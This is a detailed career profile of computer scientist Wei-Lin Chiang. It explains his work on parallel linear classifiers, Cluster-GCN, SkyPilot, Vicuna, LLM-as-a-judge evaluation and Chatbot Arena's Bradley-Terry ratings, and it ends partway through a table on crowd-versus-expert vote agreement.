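# Wei-Lin Chiang: career from National Taiwan University to UC Berkeley, LMSYS and LMArena

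## Taiwan, 2013 to 2020: Chih-Jen Lin's group and fast linear classifiers

Wei-Lin Chiang is a computer scientist and the co-founder and chief technology officer of Arena, a company that ranks AI models by users' votes. Arena grew out of research at the University of California, Berkeley, and was called LMArena until 2026, according to AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards*.

Chiang began his research in Taiwan, working on much simpler machine learning models than the chatbots that Arena ranks. He studied at National Taiwan University (NTU) for a bachelor's degree in computer science, with a minor in mathematics, from September 2013 to January 2018, and for a master's from February 2018 to July 2020, according to his undated CV, apparently from 2023. Chih-Jen Lin, a professor in the department, supervised him for both degrees, according to the speaker's biography for Chiang's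 2023 talk *Open-Source AI Projects at UC Berkeley & LMSys*.

Lin's group developed LIBSVM and LIBLINEAR, two open-source packages for training classifiers. In the talk *Large-scale Linear Classification*, Lin (2017) called LIBLINEAR one of the most used tools of its kind. At NTU, Chiang worked mostly on making this kind of software faster.

### Linear classification

A linear classifier sorts items into classes by a weighted sum of their features. For example, a classifier that separates sports news from other news could use the number of times each word occurs in an article as its features. It has one weight per word, perhaps positive for "goal" and negative for "parliament". It multiplies each count by its weight, adds up the products and puts the article under sports if the total is above zero. Training means finding weights that correctly classify articles people have already labeled.

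LIBSVM's speciality is kernel methods, which first map the features into a larger space so that the boundary between the classes can curve. This makes them slower. On news20, a collection of newsgroup posts, Lin reported about one second of training for a linear classifier and 383 seconds for a kernel method, with accuracy near 97% for both. On a set of 140,000 Japanese web documents, the linear classifier took three seconds and the kernel method almost six hours, and their accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. Linear methods do much worse on some other data. On covtype, which has only 54 features, the linear classifier reached 76% accuracy and the kernel method 96%. Text suits linear methods because each document already comes with a very large number of features.

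A common way to find the weights is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The program takes a few examples, computes which direction to move the weights to reduce the error on them, moves the weights a little that way, and repeats with the next few. Someone has to choose how large each move should be. Dual coordinate descent, the method at the centre of Chiang's 2016 paper, goes through the data one example at a time and computes the best size for each move exactly.

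### One variable at a time

In *Parallel Dual Coordinate Descent Method for Large-scale Linear Classification in Multi-core Environments* (2016), Chiang, Mu-Chu Lee and Lin set out to run this method on several processor cores at once. Chiang, the first author, was still an undergraduate, and Lee was a fellow student in the department.

Write xᵢ for the features of training example i, yᵢ for its class (+1 or −1) and w for the weights. The training problem is to choose w so as to minimise

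½ wᵀw + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢwᵀxᵢ)

The product yᵢwᵀxᵢ is positive when the classifier gets example i right. The penalty for an example falls to zero only once its product reaches 1, so a correctly classified example still incurs a penalty if its product is below 1. The term ½wᵀw discourages large weights, and the constant C sets the balance between keeping the weights small and keeping the penalties low. This is the most common form of the linear support vector machine. The paper also covers a version that squares the penalty.

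The same problem has a second form, its dual, with one variable αᵢ for each training example in place of one weight for each feature. The task is now to minimise

½ αᵀQα − Σᵢ αᵢ, with every αᵢ between 0 and C

where Qᵢⱼ = yᵢyⱼxᵢᵀxⱼ. The weights follow directly from the solution, since w = Σᵢ yᵢαᵢxᵢ. Each αᵢ therefore measures how hard example i pulls on the weights, and an example with αᵢ = 0 has no influence at all.

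Coordinate descent changes one αᵢ and holds the others fixed. With only one variable free the problem is a parabola, and its lowest point has a simple formula. A step has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient G = yᵢwᵀxᵢ − 1.
2. Replace αᵢ by αᵢ − G/Qᵢᵢ, or by the nearest limit if that falls below 0 or above C.
3. Add the change in αᵢ, times yᵢxᵢ, to w.

Suppose an example of class +1 has features (1, 1) and αᵢ = 0, the current weights are (0.2, 0.1), and C is 1. Its product with the weights is 0.3, so G is −0.7. Qᵢᵢ is 2, so αᵢ rises to 0.35 and the weights become (0.55, 0.45). The product is then exactly 1, and this example no longer incurs a penalty. Later steps for other examples will change the product again, so the program has to pass over the data many times.

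The method's speed depends on step 3, which keeps w up to date. This lets the program compute a single gradient with one pass over the features of one example, instead of going through the whole data set. Lin credited the trick to a 2008 paper by Cho-Jui Hsieh and others, and noted that kernel methods cannot use it. Lin wrote in *Release Note of LIBLINEAR 2.42* that dual coordinate descent became LIBLINEAR's default for two of its main types of classifier. A faster version would therefore reach many users without their having to change anything.

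### Why more cores did not help

Each step changes w, and the next step starts from the new w, so eight cores working on eight examples at once would each need results that the others had not finished computing. Splitting the arithmetic within one step doesn't help either when the data are sparse (most features of each example are zero), because there is too little arithmetic to divide. Lin later reported that on two sets of advertising data, this naive approach ran at about a fifth of the speed with eight threads (parallel streams of work) as with one.

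Other researchers had tried two ways to solve the problem. One was to update a batch of variables together and shrink every step to keep the combined change from overshooting. Smaller steps slow progress, and the threads also interfere with each other when they write to w. In the paper's supplementary materials, Chiang and colleagues tested this method with batches of 16, 64 and 256 on two data sets and found it slower than ordinary LIBLINEAR on a single core. They left it out of their main comparison.

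In the other approach, which was asynchronous, each thread updates its own variables without waiting for the others, even though w may have changed since the thread last read it. This is fast when it works, but the proof that it reaches the right answer relies on no thread falling too far behind. That condition can fail with more threads, and the asynchronous method failed on the covtype dataset.

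Chiang, Lee and Lin observed that many steps change nothing. If an example already has a product above 1 and its αᵢ is 0, step 2 would make αᵢ negative, but the limit keeps it at 0, so the gradient computation is wasted. Their method therefore takes a block of examples, usually a few hundred, and computes all their gradients in parallel from the same w, which is safe because w doesn't change in the meantime. It then selects the few examples whose αᵢ would actually change and updates them one after another in the ordinary way, with a fresh gradient each time. It leaves the rest of the block alone until the next pass.

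Very small blocks waste time on coordinating the threads and very large ones slow convergence, but Chiang and colleagues reported on the paper's poster that training time was about the same for any block of a few hundred examples. The full algorithm also adjusts the block size as it runs. It makes the next block 50% larger, up to a set maximum, if no example in the current block needs a change, and halves the size if too many do.

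Because all changes to w still happen in sequence, the authors could prove that the method works without assuming anything about the timing of threads. They showed that each variable chosen for an update would move by at least a fixed fraction of the largest move then available, a condition known as the Gauss-Southwell rule. An older theorem then guarantees that the program stops after finitely many steps, and a further argument shows that the weights approach the optimum as the user tightens the stopping tolerance.

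### Measured speed

The speed-ups were modest. The table gives training times in seconds for the problem above, taken from the documentation for the multi-core version of LIBLINEAR. The last column is the time on one thread divided by the time on eight.

| Data set | Examples | Features | 1 thread | 4 threads | 8 threads | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| covtype | 581,012 | 54 | 3.420 | 2.261 | 2.150 | 1.6 |
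| epsilon | 400,000 | 2,000 | 18.945 | 9.702 | 8.914 | 2.1 |
| rcv1 (news stories) | 677,399 | 47,236 | 2.553 | 1.319 | 1.091 | 2.3 |
| webspam | 350,000 | 16,609,143 | 60.986 | 28.901 | 22.843 | 2.7 |

Even these ratios slightly overstate the speedup, because the new program is slower than the old one on one thread, probably partly because it computes some gradients twice. Ordinary single-core LIBLINEAR is a fairer baseline. Against it, the download page for LIBLINEAR's multi-core version shows that eight threads cut the time from 1.935 seconds to 0.946 on the rcv1 data set and from 12.759 to 7.493 on epsilon. Eight cores therefore roughly doubled the speed, with most of the gain coming from the first four, as expected of a method that does part of its work sequentially. The stronger argument for the new method was that it did not break down, since the asynchronous rival could be just as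 fast.

### Newton's method and the work around it

Lee, Chiang and Lin's earlier paper, *Fast Matrix-vector Multiplications for Large-scale Logistic Regression on Shared-memory Systems* (2015), had made better use of the same hardware by choosing an algorithm that was easier to split. It used Newton's method, which uses the whole data set at each step and accounts for how the slope of the error changes. Multiplying the data matrix by a vector took between 82% and almost 100% of the running time, so they divided that multiplication among the cores. This left the algorithm unchanged, so they didn't need a new proof of convergence.

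The speed-up depended heavily on how the threads combined their results. There was almost none when all threads added their results to one shared vector, with a lock to prevent collisions. But the simple code beat Intel's commercial library on almost every data set when each thread kept its own running total and the program summed the totals at the end. According to the software's documentation, this solver runs between 4.4 and 6.9 times as fast with eight threads as with one. In his slides for the paper, Chiang mentioned a user at the University of Southern California whose training time had dropped from over 30 hours to 5.

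LIBLINEAR kept both methods because they suit different problems. Raising C makes the problem harder, and when Lin raised it from 1 to 100 on news20, coordinate descent slowed from 2.5 seconds to 28.6, while Newton's method slowed only from 8.6 to 11.1. At each step, however, Newton's method must solve a smaller problem by repeated approximation, which is slow on badly scaled data. A change of variables called preconditioning can make the smaller problem easier, but it is hard to find a preconditioner that helps in most situations. Hsia, Chiang and Lin worked on this difficulty in *Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient Methods in Truncated Newton Frameworks for Large-scale Linear Classification*, which won the Best Paper Award at the 2018 Asian Conference on Machine Learning.

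### From one machine to many

Lin's group had also tried to spread training over several machines. In his 2017 talk, Lin called it "a big mistake" to have done so before working on multi-core processors. Very few people used the distributed code, whereas the multi-core version immediately gained many users. Lin suspected that not many people had data too big for one machine, and that differences between computer systems mattered more than the group had thought. He advised academics to do distributed work with industry.

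Chiang's two undergraduate internships fit that advice, and he lists Lin as a mentor on both. He says that at Microsoft in Redmond, from July to October 2016, he implemented Newton's method on REEF, the company's distributed computing platform, to predict clicks on advertisements, a problem he describes as billion-scale. His CV has no figure for the result. From July to September 2017, he says, he worked at Alibaba in Hangzhou on KunPeng, a parameter server, which is a system that stores a model's weights on central machines while many others compute the updates. He reports cutting the training time of advertising and recommendation models by 5% to 30%.

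Two papers on distributed training followed. *Limited-memory Common-directions Method for Distributed L1-regularized Linear Classification* (2018), by Chiang, Li and colleagues, concerned L1 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights and gives a smaller model. Lin saw little reason to use it on a single machine, but practitioners with distributed systems had told him they needed it. Chiang and his colleagues criticised the search directions of OWLQN, then the main method for this problem, and adapted an existing method for the squared penalty. *Manifold Identification for Ultimately Communication Efficient Distributed Optimization*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020, concerned the amount of data that machines must exchange during training. Chiang shared first authorship with Yu-Sheng Li, and Ching-pei Lee was the third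 author.

According to Chiang, his early work won first prize in the department's Undergraduate Research Award in 2016. In 2017 it won first prize in the university's Bachelor Thesis Award and an Innovative Undergraduate Research Award from Taiwan's Ministry of Science and Technology. For his master's thesis, he moved from linear models to graph convolutional networks, a kind of neural network for linked data that he had started working on during an internship at Google.

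## Cluster-GCN, 2019: training large graph networks

Chiang's CV lists an internship at Google Research in Mountain View from December 2018 to March 2019, with Cho-Jui Hsieh and Si Si as mentors. Hsieh, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), had co-written the 2008 paper behind the coordinate descent method that Chiang sped up as an undergraduate.

The internship led to a method for training neural networks on graphs with millions of nodes. Chiang, Liu and colleagues presented it in *Cluster-GCN* at KDD, a data-mining conference, in August 2019. Chiang was the first author and listed NTU as his affiliation. The second author, Xuanqing Liu of UCLA, was also a Google intern. The other authors were Yang Li, Samy Bengio and the two mentors.

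Chiang turned the work into his master's thesis, *Efficient Algorithms for Training Deep and Large Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020). Lin, his supervisor, is not an author of the Cluster-GCN paper. The thesis adds a longer introduction to the subject and an appendix on training the same networks with Newton's method, which Chiang had already used for linear classifiers. The appendix contains the derivation but no experiments.

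### What a graph convolutional network computes

A graph is a set of items, called nodes, with links between some of them. In the thesis's opening example, the nodes are scientific papers and the links are citations. Some papers have a topic label, such as computer vision or language processing, and the task is to predict the topics of the rest. A linear classifier would use only the words in each paper. A graph convolutional network (GCN) also uses information from linked papers, since a paper that cites many vision papers is probably about vision.

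Each node starts with a list of numbers, its features. One layer of the network updates the lists of all the nodes at once:

Xₗ₊₁ = σ(A′XₗWₗ)

Xₗ has one row for each node, with that node's numbers after l layers. A′ is the table of links, scaled so that multiplying by it averages each node with its neighbours. Wₗ contains the layer's weights, and σ replaces negative results with zero. If a node has the value 4 and its three neighbours have 1, 2 and 5, the average is 3, and a weight of 0.5 makes the node's new value 1.5. After two layers a node's value also depends on its neighbours' neighbours, and after three layers on nodes three links away.

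### Why large graphs are hard

Stochastic gradient descent computes the error on a small batch of examples at each step. This takes little computation in most neural networks, because the error on each example depends only on that example. In a graph convolutional network (GCN), the error depends on a neighbourhood that grows with every layer.

Suppose every node has 10 links and the network has three layers. To compute one node's output, the program needs the second-layer values of its 10 neighbours. Those depend on the first-layer values of up to 100 more nodes, which depend on the features of up to 1,000 more. One prediction can therefore involve 1,110 other nodes, and a fourth layer would raise that to 11,110. Neighbourhoods overlap in real graphs, which lowers the count, but it can still be very large. *CoRe-GNN* (Joly, Keriven and Roumy, 2026) cites an average of about 600,000 nodes,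 a quarter of the graph, within four links of a node in ogbn-products, a benchmark graph of Amazon products.

Full-batch training, the original way to train a GCN, computes every node at once. It wastes no computation, but it has to keep every node's values at every layer in memory, and it updates the weights only once per pass over the data. GraphSAGE uses small batches and samples a fixed number of neighbours for each node, by default 25 at one layer and 10 at the other. The number of nodes needed still multiplies with each layer, but more slowly. VR-GCN samples as few as two neighbours and uses previously saved values for the others, so it also has to store values for the whole graph.

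Chiang and his co-authors compared training methods by how often each one reuses a node's computed values in the next layer. Full-batch training reuses them once for each of the node's links, while training on a small random batch from a large graph hardly reuses them at all. If a batch can use only the links among its own nodes, the total reuse equals the number of those links, so the best batch is a group of nodes with as many internal links as possible. Programs for finding such groups already existed.

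### The algorithm

In its simplest form, Cluster-GCN has four steps:

1. Cut the graph into clusters with many links inside them and few between them. An existing program called METIS does this once, before training.
2. Pick a cluster at random and ignore every link that leaves it.
3. Run all the layers of the network on that cluster alone, and compute the error on its labeled nodes.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the error, and return to step 2.

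Without the links between clusters, no cluster affects another, and the total error becomes a weighted sum of separate errors:

ℒ = Σₜ (|Vₜ|/N) ℒₜ

Here ℒₜ is the average error on cluster t, |Vₜ| is the number of nodes in that cluster and N is the number in the whole graph. This form lets SGD train on one cluster at a time. With three layers, a cluster of 1,000 nodes requires 3,000 node computations and can provide up to 1,000 training examples, regardless of how many links each node has.

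The next table shows how computing time and memory use grow, leaving out constant factors. L is the number of layers, M the number of links, F the number of values per node, b the number of nodes in a batch and r the number of neighbours sampled per node. All four methods also have to store the weights.

| Method | Time per pass over the data | Memory for node values |
|---|---|---|
| Full-batch | LMF + LNF² | LNF |
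| GraphSAGE | rᴸNF² | brᴸF |
| VR-GCN | LMF + LNF² + rᴸNF² | LNF |
| Cluster-GCN | LMF + LNF² | bLF |

Cluster-GCN takes the same time per pass as full-batch training, but its memory use depends on the size of the batch instead of the size of the graph. It also updates the weights many times per pass.

To test whether the clustering mattered, Chiang and colleagues split three graphs into ten parts, either with the clustering algorithm METIS or at random, and trained for the same number of passes. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which is out of 100 and penalises both wrong and missed labels. Using METIS instead of a random split raised the score from 78.4 to 82.5 on Cora and from 78.9 to 79.9 on Pubmed, two small citation networks, and from 68.1 to 92.9 on PPI, a graph of protein interactions. A random split into ten parts keeps only about a tenth of the links, and the researchers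 concluded that graphs should not be split randomly.

### Two repairs

Besides losing links, clustering tends to produce groups of nodes that are unlike the graph as a whole. In the Reddit dataset, the nodes are posts and the 41 labels are the communities they appeared in. Most METIS clusters there were heavily skewed toward a few labels, so successive training steps could pull the weights in different directions.

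Cluster-GCN's remedy was to cut the graph into many more, smaller clusters and combine several random ones in each batch, restoring the links between them. On Reddit, training converged better with batches of five clusters out of 1,500 than with single clusters out of 300, although the batches were about the same size. The main benefit was probably the mixing of labels, because each pass through the data restores few of the lost links. The main Reddit experiments used 20 of the 1,500 clusters per batch, and even then any two clusters shared a batch in only about 1.3% of passes. The main experiments on PPI and the smaller of two Amazon graphs used one cluster per batch, without this remedy.

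The other repair is for networks with many layers. Each layer averages a node with its neighbours, so after several layers the information from the first ones can get lost. Chiang and his co-authors gave the node's own values more weight:

Xₗ₊₁ = σ((Ã + λ diag(Ã))XₗWₗ)

Ã averages over a node and its neighbours, diag(Ã) keeps only the node's own share of that average, and λ sets how much of that share to add. A node with nine neighbours normally has a weight of 1/10, the same as each neighbour. With λ = 1, its weight becomes 2/10 and each neighbour's stays at 1/10.

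On PPI, this raised the best validation score of an eight-layer network from 43.1 to 96.2 within 200 passes. But a five-layer network reached 98.3 without it, and none of the deeper networks scored higher.

### Speed, memory and accuracy

The largest public graph that Chiang and his co-authors knew of for testing GCNs was Reddit, with 232,965 nodes. They built one ten times as large, Amazon2M, from records of which Amazon products people bought together. It has 2,449,029 products and 61,859,140 links, and the task is to predict each product's category from its description and links. They trained on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor with 16 GB of memory.

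| Layers | Time, VR-GCN | Time, Cluster-GCN | Memory, VR-GCN | Memory, Cluster-GCN | F1, VR-GCN | F1, Cluster-GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 337 s | 1,223 s | 7.5 GB | 2.2 GB | 89.03 | 89.00 |
| 3 | 1,961 s | 1,523 s | 11.2 GB | 2.2 GB | 90.21 | 90.21 |
| 4 | out of memory | 2,289 s | out of memory | 2.2 GB | – | 90.41 |

Cluster-GCN's clearest gain was in memory. VR-GCN needed about 3.7 GB more for each layer, enough to store roughly 400 numbers for every product in the graph. A Cluster-GCN batch contained ten of the 15,000 clusters, or a little over 1,100 products on average, so an extra layer added almost no memory. The four-layer network took about 36 minutes to train according to the paper's abstract, or 38 based on the time in the table. The abstract also says that all existing methods ran out of memory at four layers, but the paper compares Cluster-GCN only with VR-GCN on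 this graph.

Cluster-GCN's speed advantage depended on the number of layers. On Amazon2M, VR-GCN was more than three times as fast with two layers and just as accurate, and going from two layers to four raised accuracy by only 1.4 points. These times exclude the 148 seconds METIS took to partition the graph, but Cluster-GCN would still be faster at three layers if they were included. On PPI, Cluster-GCN was faster at every depth, measured over 200 passes through the data. Going from two layers to six raised its time from 53 seconds to 157, and VR-GCN's from 104 to 1,956.

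On the smaller Amazon graph, Cluster-GCN was slower than VR-GCN with both two and four layers. Chiang and his co-authors suggested this was because they had written Cluster-GCN in PyTorch, while VR-GCN ran on TensorFlow, which was then much faster at multiplying sparse matrices.

On the PPI dataset, a five-layer network trained with Cluster-GCN, using 2,048 values per node, reached an F1 score of 99.36. The previous best was 98.71, so this halved the remaining error. On the Reddit dataset, a four-layer network scored 96.60, slightly above the previous best of 96.36.

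### What dropping links costs

A 2021 survey, *Sampling methods for efficient training of graph convolutional networks*, describes Cluster-GCN as a heuristic that outperformed earlier methods but that does not explicitly correct the bias from training on part of the graph. Later experiments give some idea of how large this bias is.

Joly and colleagues compared a GCN that uses all the links with one that uses only those inside clusters. Accuracy fell from 81.6% to 76.1% on Cora and from 71.9% to 70.2% on ogbn-arxiv, a larger citation network. On road networks, where the right label depends on distant nodes, accuracy fell from 32.9% to 27.4% for Paris but hardly changed for London. Their own method, which adds a coarse summary of the links between clusters, reached about 44% on both cities' networks.

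These figures probably overstate the loss from Cluster-GCN itself, because Joly and colleagues kept the clusters fixed instead of randomly merging them. Their version scored 89.1% on Reddit, far below the 96.6 reported in 2019, though the networks also differed in other ways.

Wang, Vaysse and colleagues (2026) challenged the case for clustering more directly in *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks*. They split the nodes into new random batches for every pass and kept only the links inside each batch. This beat Cluster-GCN on all three large graphs they tried, by 83.1% to 81.5% on ogbn-products, 72.5% to 71.7% on ogbn-arxiv and 84.0% to 81.0% on the social network Pokec. Full-batch training also beat Cluster-GCN on ogbn-arxiv and Pokec.

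Wang and colleagues attribute their result to random batches resembling the whole graph, which keeps the training steps consistent with one another, whereas METIS produces clusters that differ systematically. The random merging in Cluster-GCN was meant to reduce this same weakness. The 2019 comparison used different graphs and always ten parts, so the new result does not simply reverse it. Wang and colleagues tuned the number of batches and recommend starting with two, which keeps about half the links in each pass. Cluster-GCN still needed much less memory on Pokec, at 10.7 GB against 28.7 GB for random batches and 55.4 GB for the full graph.

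### Later use

Cluster-GCN became a standard method. Leskovec (2023) taught it in the Stanford course *Machine Learning with Graphs* as one of three ways to scale up graph networks. Two widely used graph-learning libraries, PyG and Deep Graph Library (DGL), include it. PyG's *Source code for torch_geometric.loader.cluster* has one component that cuts the graph with METIS and another that merges clusters into batches, and it cites the paper for both. Neither component is among the removals listed in the release notes for PyG 2.8. PyG's Reddit example, in Debian's *cluster_gcn_reddit.py*, keeps the paper's setting of 1,500 clusters with 20 in each batch. DGL offers the method as *ClusterGCNSampler*.

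Cluster-GCN is available in libraries, but that doesn't make it the usual choice. *Communication-free Sampling and 4D Hybrid Parallelism for Scalable Mini-batch GNN Training* (2026) lists it under one of three widely used families of methods, but describes GraphSAGE-style neighbour sampling as the common choice in practice because it is simple and accurate. For much larger graphs, *Billion-Scale Graph Foundation Models* (2026) calls clustering a common way to form batches, but notes that clusters can vary greatly in size and differ from the graph as a whole. Its proposed method still starts from clusters, but measures how much the mix of node and link types in each one differs from that of the full graph.

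## Berkeley, 2020 to mid-2024: cloud systems, Vicuna and Chatbot Arena

Chiang began a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2020. His adviser was Ion Stoica, the director of the Sky Computing Lab. Until early 2023, Chiang worked mostly on databases and cloud computing. In the summer of 2021, he interned on Amazon's Product Graph team in Seattle, where he worked on getting a language model to extract information from web pages with only a few labeled examples.

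He was joint second author of *Balsa* (2022), a system that learns to plan database queries without copying an expert-designed planner. It begins training in a simulator to avoid disastrously slow plans, then runs plans and learns from how long they take.

### SkyPilot: choosing a cloud

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out computers, but their prices differ, some hardware is available from only one of them, and moving a job between them is difficult. *SkyPilot* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presented a program that chooses among them for the user. Zongheng Yang and Zhanghao Wu shared first authorship, and Chiang was the fourth of eleven authors.

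The user describes a job as a series of tasks and lists the hardware that each task could use. SkyPilot then does the following:

1. It looks up every combination of provider, location and machine that meets the requirements. A request for one Nvidia V100 graphics processor had 79 matches.
2. It picks a match for each task so that the whole job costs as little, or finishes as early, as possible.
3. It rents the machines. If a location has none free, it rules that location out for a while and returns to step 2.
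4. It copies the data to the machines and runs the tasks.

When the aim is to save money, step 2 minimises

Σᵥ cᵥ(kᵥ) + Σ₍ᵤ,ᵥ₎ qᵤᵥ(kᵤ, kᵥ)

Here kᵥ is the machine chosen for task v, and cᵥ is the cost of running the task on it. The second sum covers each pair of tasks in which v uses the output of u, and qᵤᵥ is the charge for moving that output. Because of these charges, choosing the cheapest machine for each task may not minimize the total cost of the job.

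One test involved training an image-recognition model on 150 GB of data stored with Amazon, then using it to label 100 million images. Training cost $85 on Amazon's V100 machines, compared with $44 on Google's specialised chips plus $13 to move the data, so SkyPilot sent the training to Google. It then sent the finished model back to Amazon, which had the cheapest chips for labeling, and that step cost $5. The total was $62, against about $76 for using Google alone and $90 for Amazon alone. With four times as much data, the transfer would have cost more than it saved, so SkyPilot kept the training at Amazon.

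These choices depended on the user estimating how long each task would take. Without those estimates, SkyPilot picked the machine with the lowest hourly price, which could be slow enough to cost more overall.

SkyPilot could also use spot machines, spare capacity that providers rent out cheaply but can take back at any time. Yang and colleagues ran 40 genetics jobs on them. When SkyPilot moved interrupted jobs to another region, the last one finished after about 16 hours, compared with 32 hours when they stayed in the same region. The team called this a favourable case because the new region could have been worse. Chiang was second author, after Wu, of a follow-up paper on using spot machines to meet deadlines. It won a best paper award at the same conference in 2024, according to SkyPilot's *Concept* page.

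### ChatGPT and Vicuna

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, when Chiang was in the third year of his doctorate. He told the journalist Matt Quinn that it "completely changed how I think about the future", and he began to ask what research he could do that would be relevant to it. Felicis, an investor in Chiang's company, published Quinn's profile, *In The Arena*, on its website.

Chiang and eight other students responded by building a chatbot, which he described to Quinn as a "weekend project". LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) announced it on March 30. The students started from LLaMA, a language model from Meta that could continue a text but had not been trained for conversation. They fine-tuned it on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted on a website called ShareGPT, so Vicuna learned largely by imitating ChatGPT.

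The students adapted the training code of Alpaca, a similar chatbot from Stanford. They counted errors only on the chatbot's side of each conversation, so that the model learned to answer users instead of imitating them. They also made the model handle texts four times as long as Alpaca could. Training the larger version, with 13 billion weights, took a day on eight graphics processors. The students used SkyPilot to find cheap spot machines, which cut the cost from about $1,000 to $300.

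According to the announcement's title, Vicuna had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. This figure came from scores given by GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. GPT-4 wrote most of the 80 test questions, which covered eight categories. It then compared Vicuna's answers with those of one other chatbot at a time and scored each answer out of 10. The table shows the total scores out of 800.

| Opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna's total as a share of opponent's |
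|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 513 | 694 | 135% |
| Alpaca | 583 | 704 | 121% |
| Google Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

Vicuna's total score from GPT-4 ranged from 638 to 704 depending on the opponent, so GPT-4's scoring wasn't consistent. A high percentage was also fairly easy to reach, since LLaMA scored 74% as high as Vicuna without being trained on conversations.

The team called the test "fun and non-scientific". It warned that language models tend to make things up, that GPT-4 was not very good at judging mathematics and code, and that there was still no settled way to evaluate chatbots.

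Chiang's name comes first in the citation for Vicuna only because the students are listed alphabetically. The contacts for the project were Lianmin Zheng, another of Stoica's students, and Hao Zhang. The group behind Vicuna was LMSYS. Anastasios Angelopoulos, a Berkeley statistician who later founded the company Arena with Chiang and Stoica, said that Zheng and Ying Sheng, a Stanford student, created LMSYS and that it started as "like a student club". LMSYS says it began in 2023 as a collaboration between Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, the University of California, San Diego, and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. LMSYS released its code for training, running and testing chatbots as FastChat.

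### Language models as judges

After Vicuna, the group studied whether GPT-4 could be trusted as a judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) reported the results that June. Zheng, Chiang and Sheng were joint first authors.

They wrote a new test by hand, MT-Bench, with 80 questions that each have a follow-up. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. They also looked for ways in which a judge could go wrong:

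- **Order.** The researchers showed judges two similar answers and then swapped them. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, did so in only 24%, and usually preferred whichever answer came first.
- **Padding.** They lengthened 23 answers by repeating a list in different words. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 fell for this 91% of the time, and GPT-4 9% of the time.
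- **Mathematics.** GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes on problems that it could solve when asked separately. With a correct solution to refer to, it did so in 3.

GPT-4 also seemed to favor its own answers, but the researchers had too little data to be sure. To deal with the order problem, they ran each comparison twice, with the answers swapped, and counted a win only if both verdicts agreed. GPT-4's verdicts then matched those of human voters more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. This made GPT-4 a cheap substitute for human votes, but the researchers still needed human votes to check it against.

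### Chatbot Arena

Those votes came partly from a website that the group had opened a few weeks after Vicuna. Chiang described its origins in a 2024 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *In the Arena*. The team already had a site where people could try Vicuna, and added other models to it. Users wanted to compare the models, so the team put two side by side. It then hid the names and asked people to vote, so that, in Chiang's words, "the community decides which one is better, not us".

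A visitor to Chatbot Arena typed any prompt and received answers from two models that the site had picked. They could send as many more messages as they liked before voting for one of the models, a tie or "both are bad". The site showed the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a later study of the votes, points out that this kept people from judging a model by its reputation. That mattered because LMSYS was ranking its own model.

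*Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), published on May 3, gave an initial ranking of nine open models based on 4,700 votes, with Vicuna first. A week later, *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (LMSYS, 2023) added GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude. *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (LMSYS, 2023) ranked GPT-4 first, based on 27,000 votes.

### From votes to ratings

Fifty models make 1,225 possible pairs, too many to test each one thoroughly. The Arena therefore gave every model a rating and used the ratings to predict the result of any pairing. If model A has rating r and model B has rating s, then

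P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s − r)/400))

This is the Bradley-Terry model. If A has 1,100 points and B has 1,000, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to the power of −0.25 is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is about 0.64, so A should win 64% of the time. A lead of 200 points gives 76%. Only the difference matters, so adding 500 points to every model would not change these percentages.

The program looks for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose A won 64 of 100 votes against B, and B won 64 of 100 against C. The best fit puts A 100 points above B and B 100 above C. It also predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time, although no votes compared the two. Real votes are less consistent. A may do well against B and badly against C, and the ratings are then a compromise between those results.

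This calculation is a form of logistic regression, a type of linear classification that Chiang had worked on in Taiwan. Each vote is a training example, its features are the two models, one coded as +1 and the other as −1, and the ratings are the weights.

At first the Arena used Elo ratings, the system from chess. Elo uses the same formula but adjusts the ratings after each game, so recent games count for more. This suits chess players, who improve or decline, but most of the models did not change. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced in December that the site would fit all the votes together, counting a tie as half a win for each side. The order of the votes no longer mattered, the ratings became more stable, and the margins of error were more accurate.

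The new method assumes that a model stays the same, so LMSYS began to rate different versions of GPT-4 separately. The March 2023 version had 1,201 points and the June version had 1,152, so voters should prefer the older one about 57% of the time. LMSYS couldn't yet tell whether the model had become worse, because the older version was taken off the site in June and so had been compared with different models, perhaps by a different mix of users.

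### Checking the crowd

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues set out the full method in the paper *Chatbot Arena* in March 2024. By January of that year, the site had received about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50 models. About 77% of the conversations were in English.

The paper's rankings accounted for uncertainty. Each rating has a margin of error, and a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose margins lie entirely above its own. Models too close to separate can therefore share a rank. The researchers also proposed choosing pairs of models for which another vote would most reduce the uncertainty. In a simulation, estimating the win rates between models to a given precision took 4,400 votes with this method and 6,800 with random pairs. The difference was small for the ratings, at 16,400 votes versus 17,200.

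To check the quality of the votes, the researchers had Berkeley graduate students, acting as experts, rejudge 160 random battles between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models. The students didn't know which model had written each answer. They spent three to five minutes on each battle and checked facts with a search engine.

| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Crowd agreed with experts | Experts agreed with each other | GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, crowd | GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, experts |
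|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 73% and 78% | 90% | 81% | 89% and 87% |
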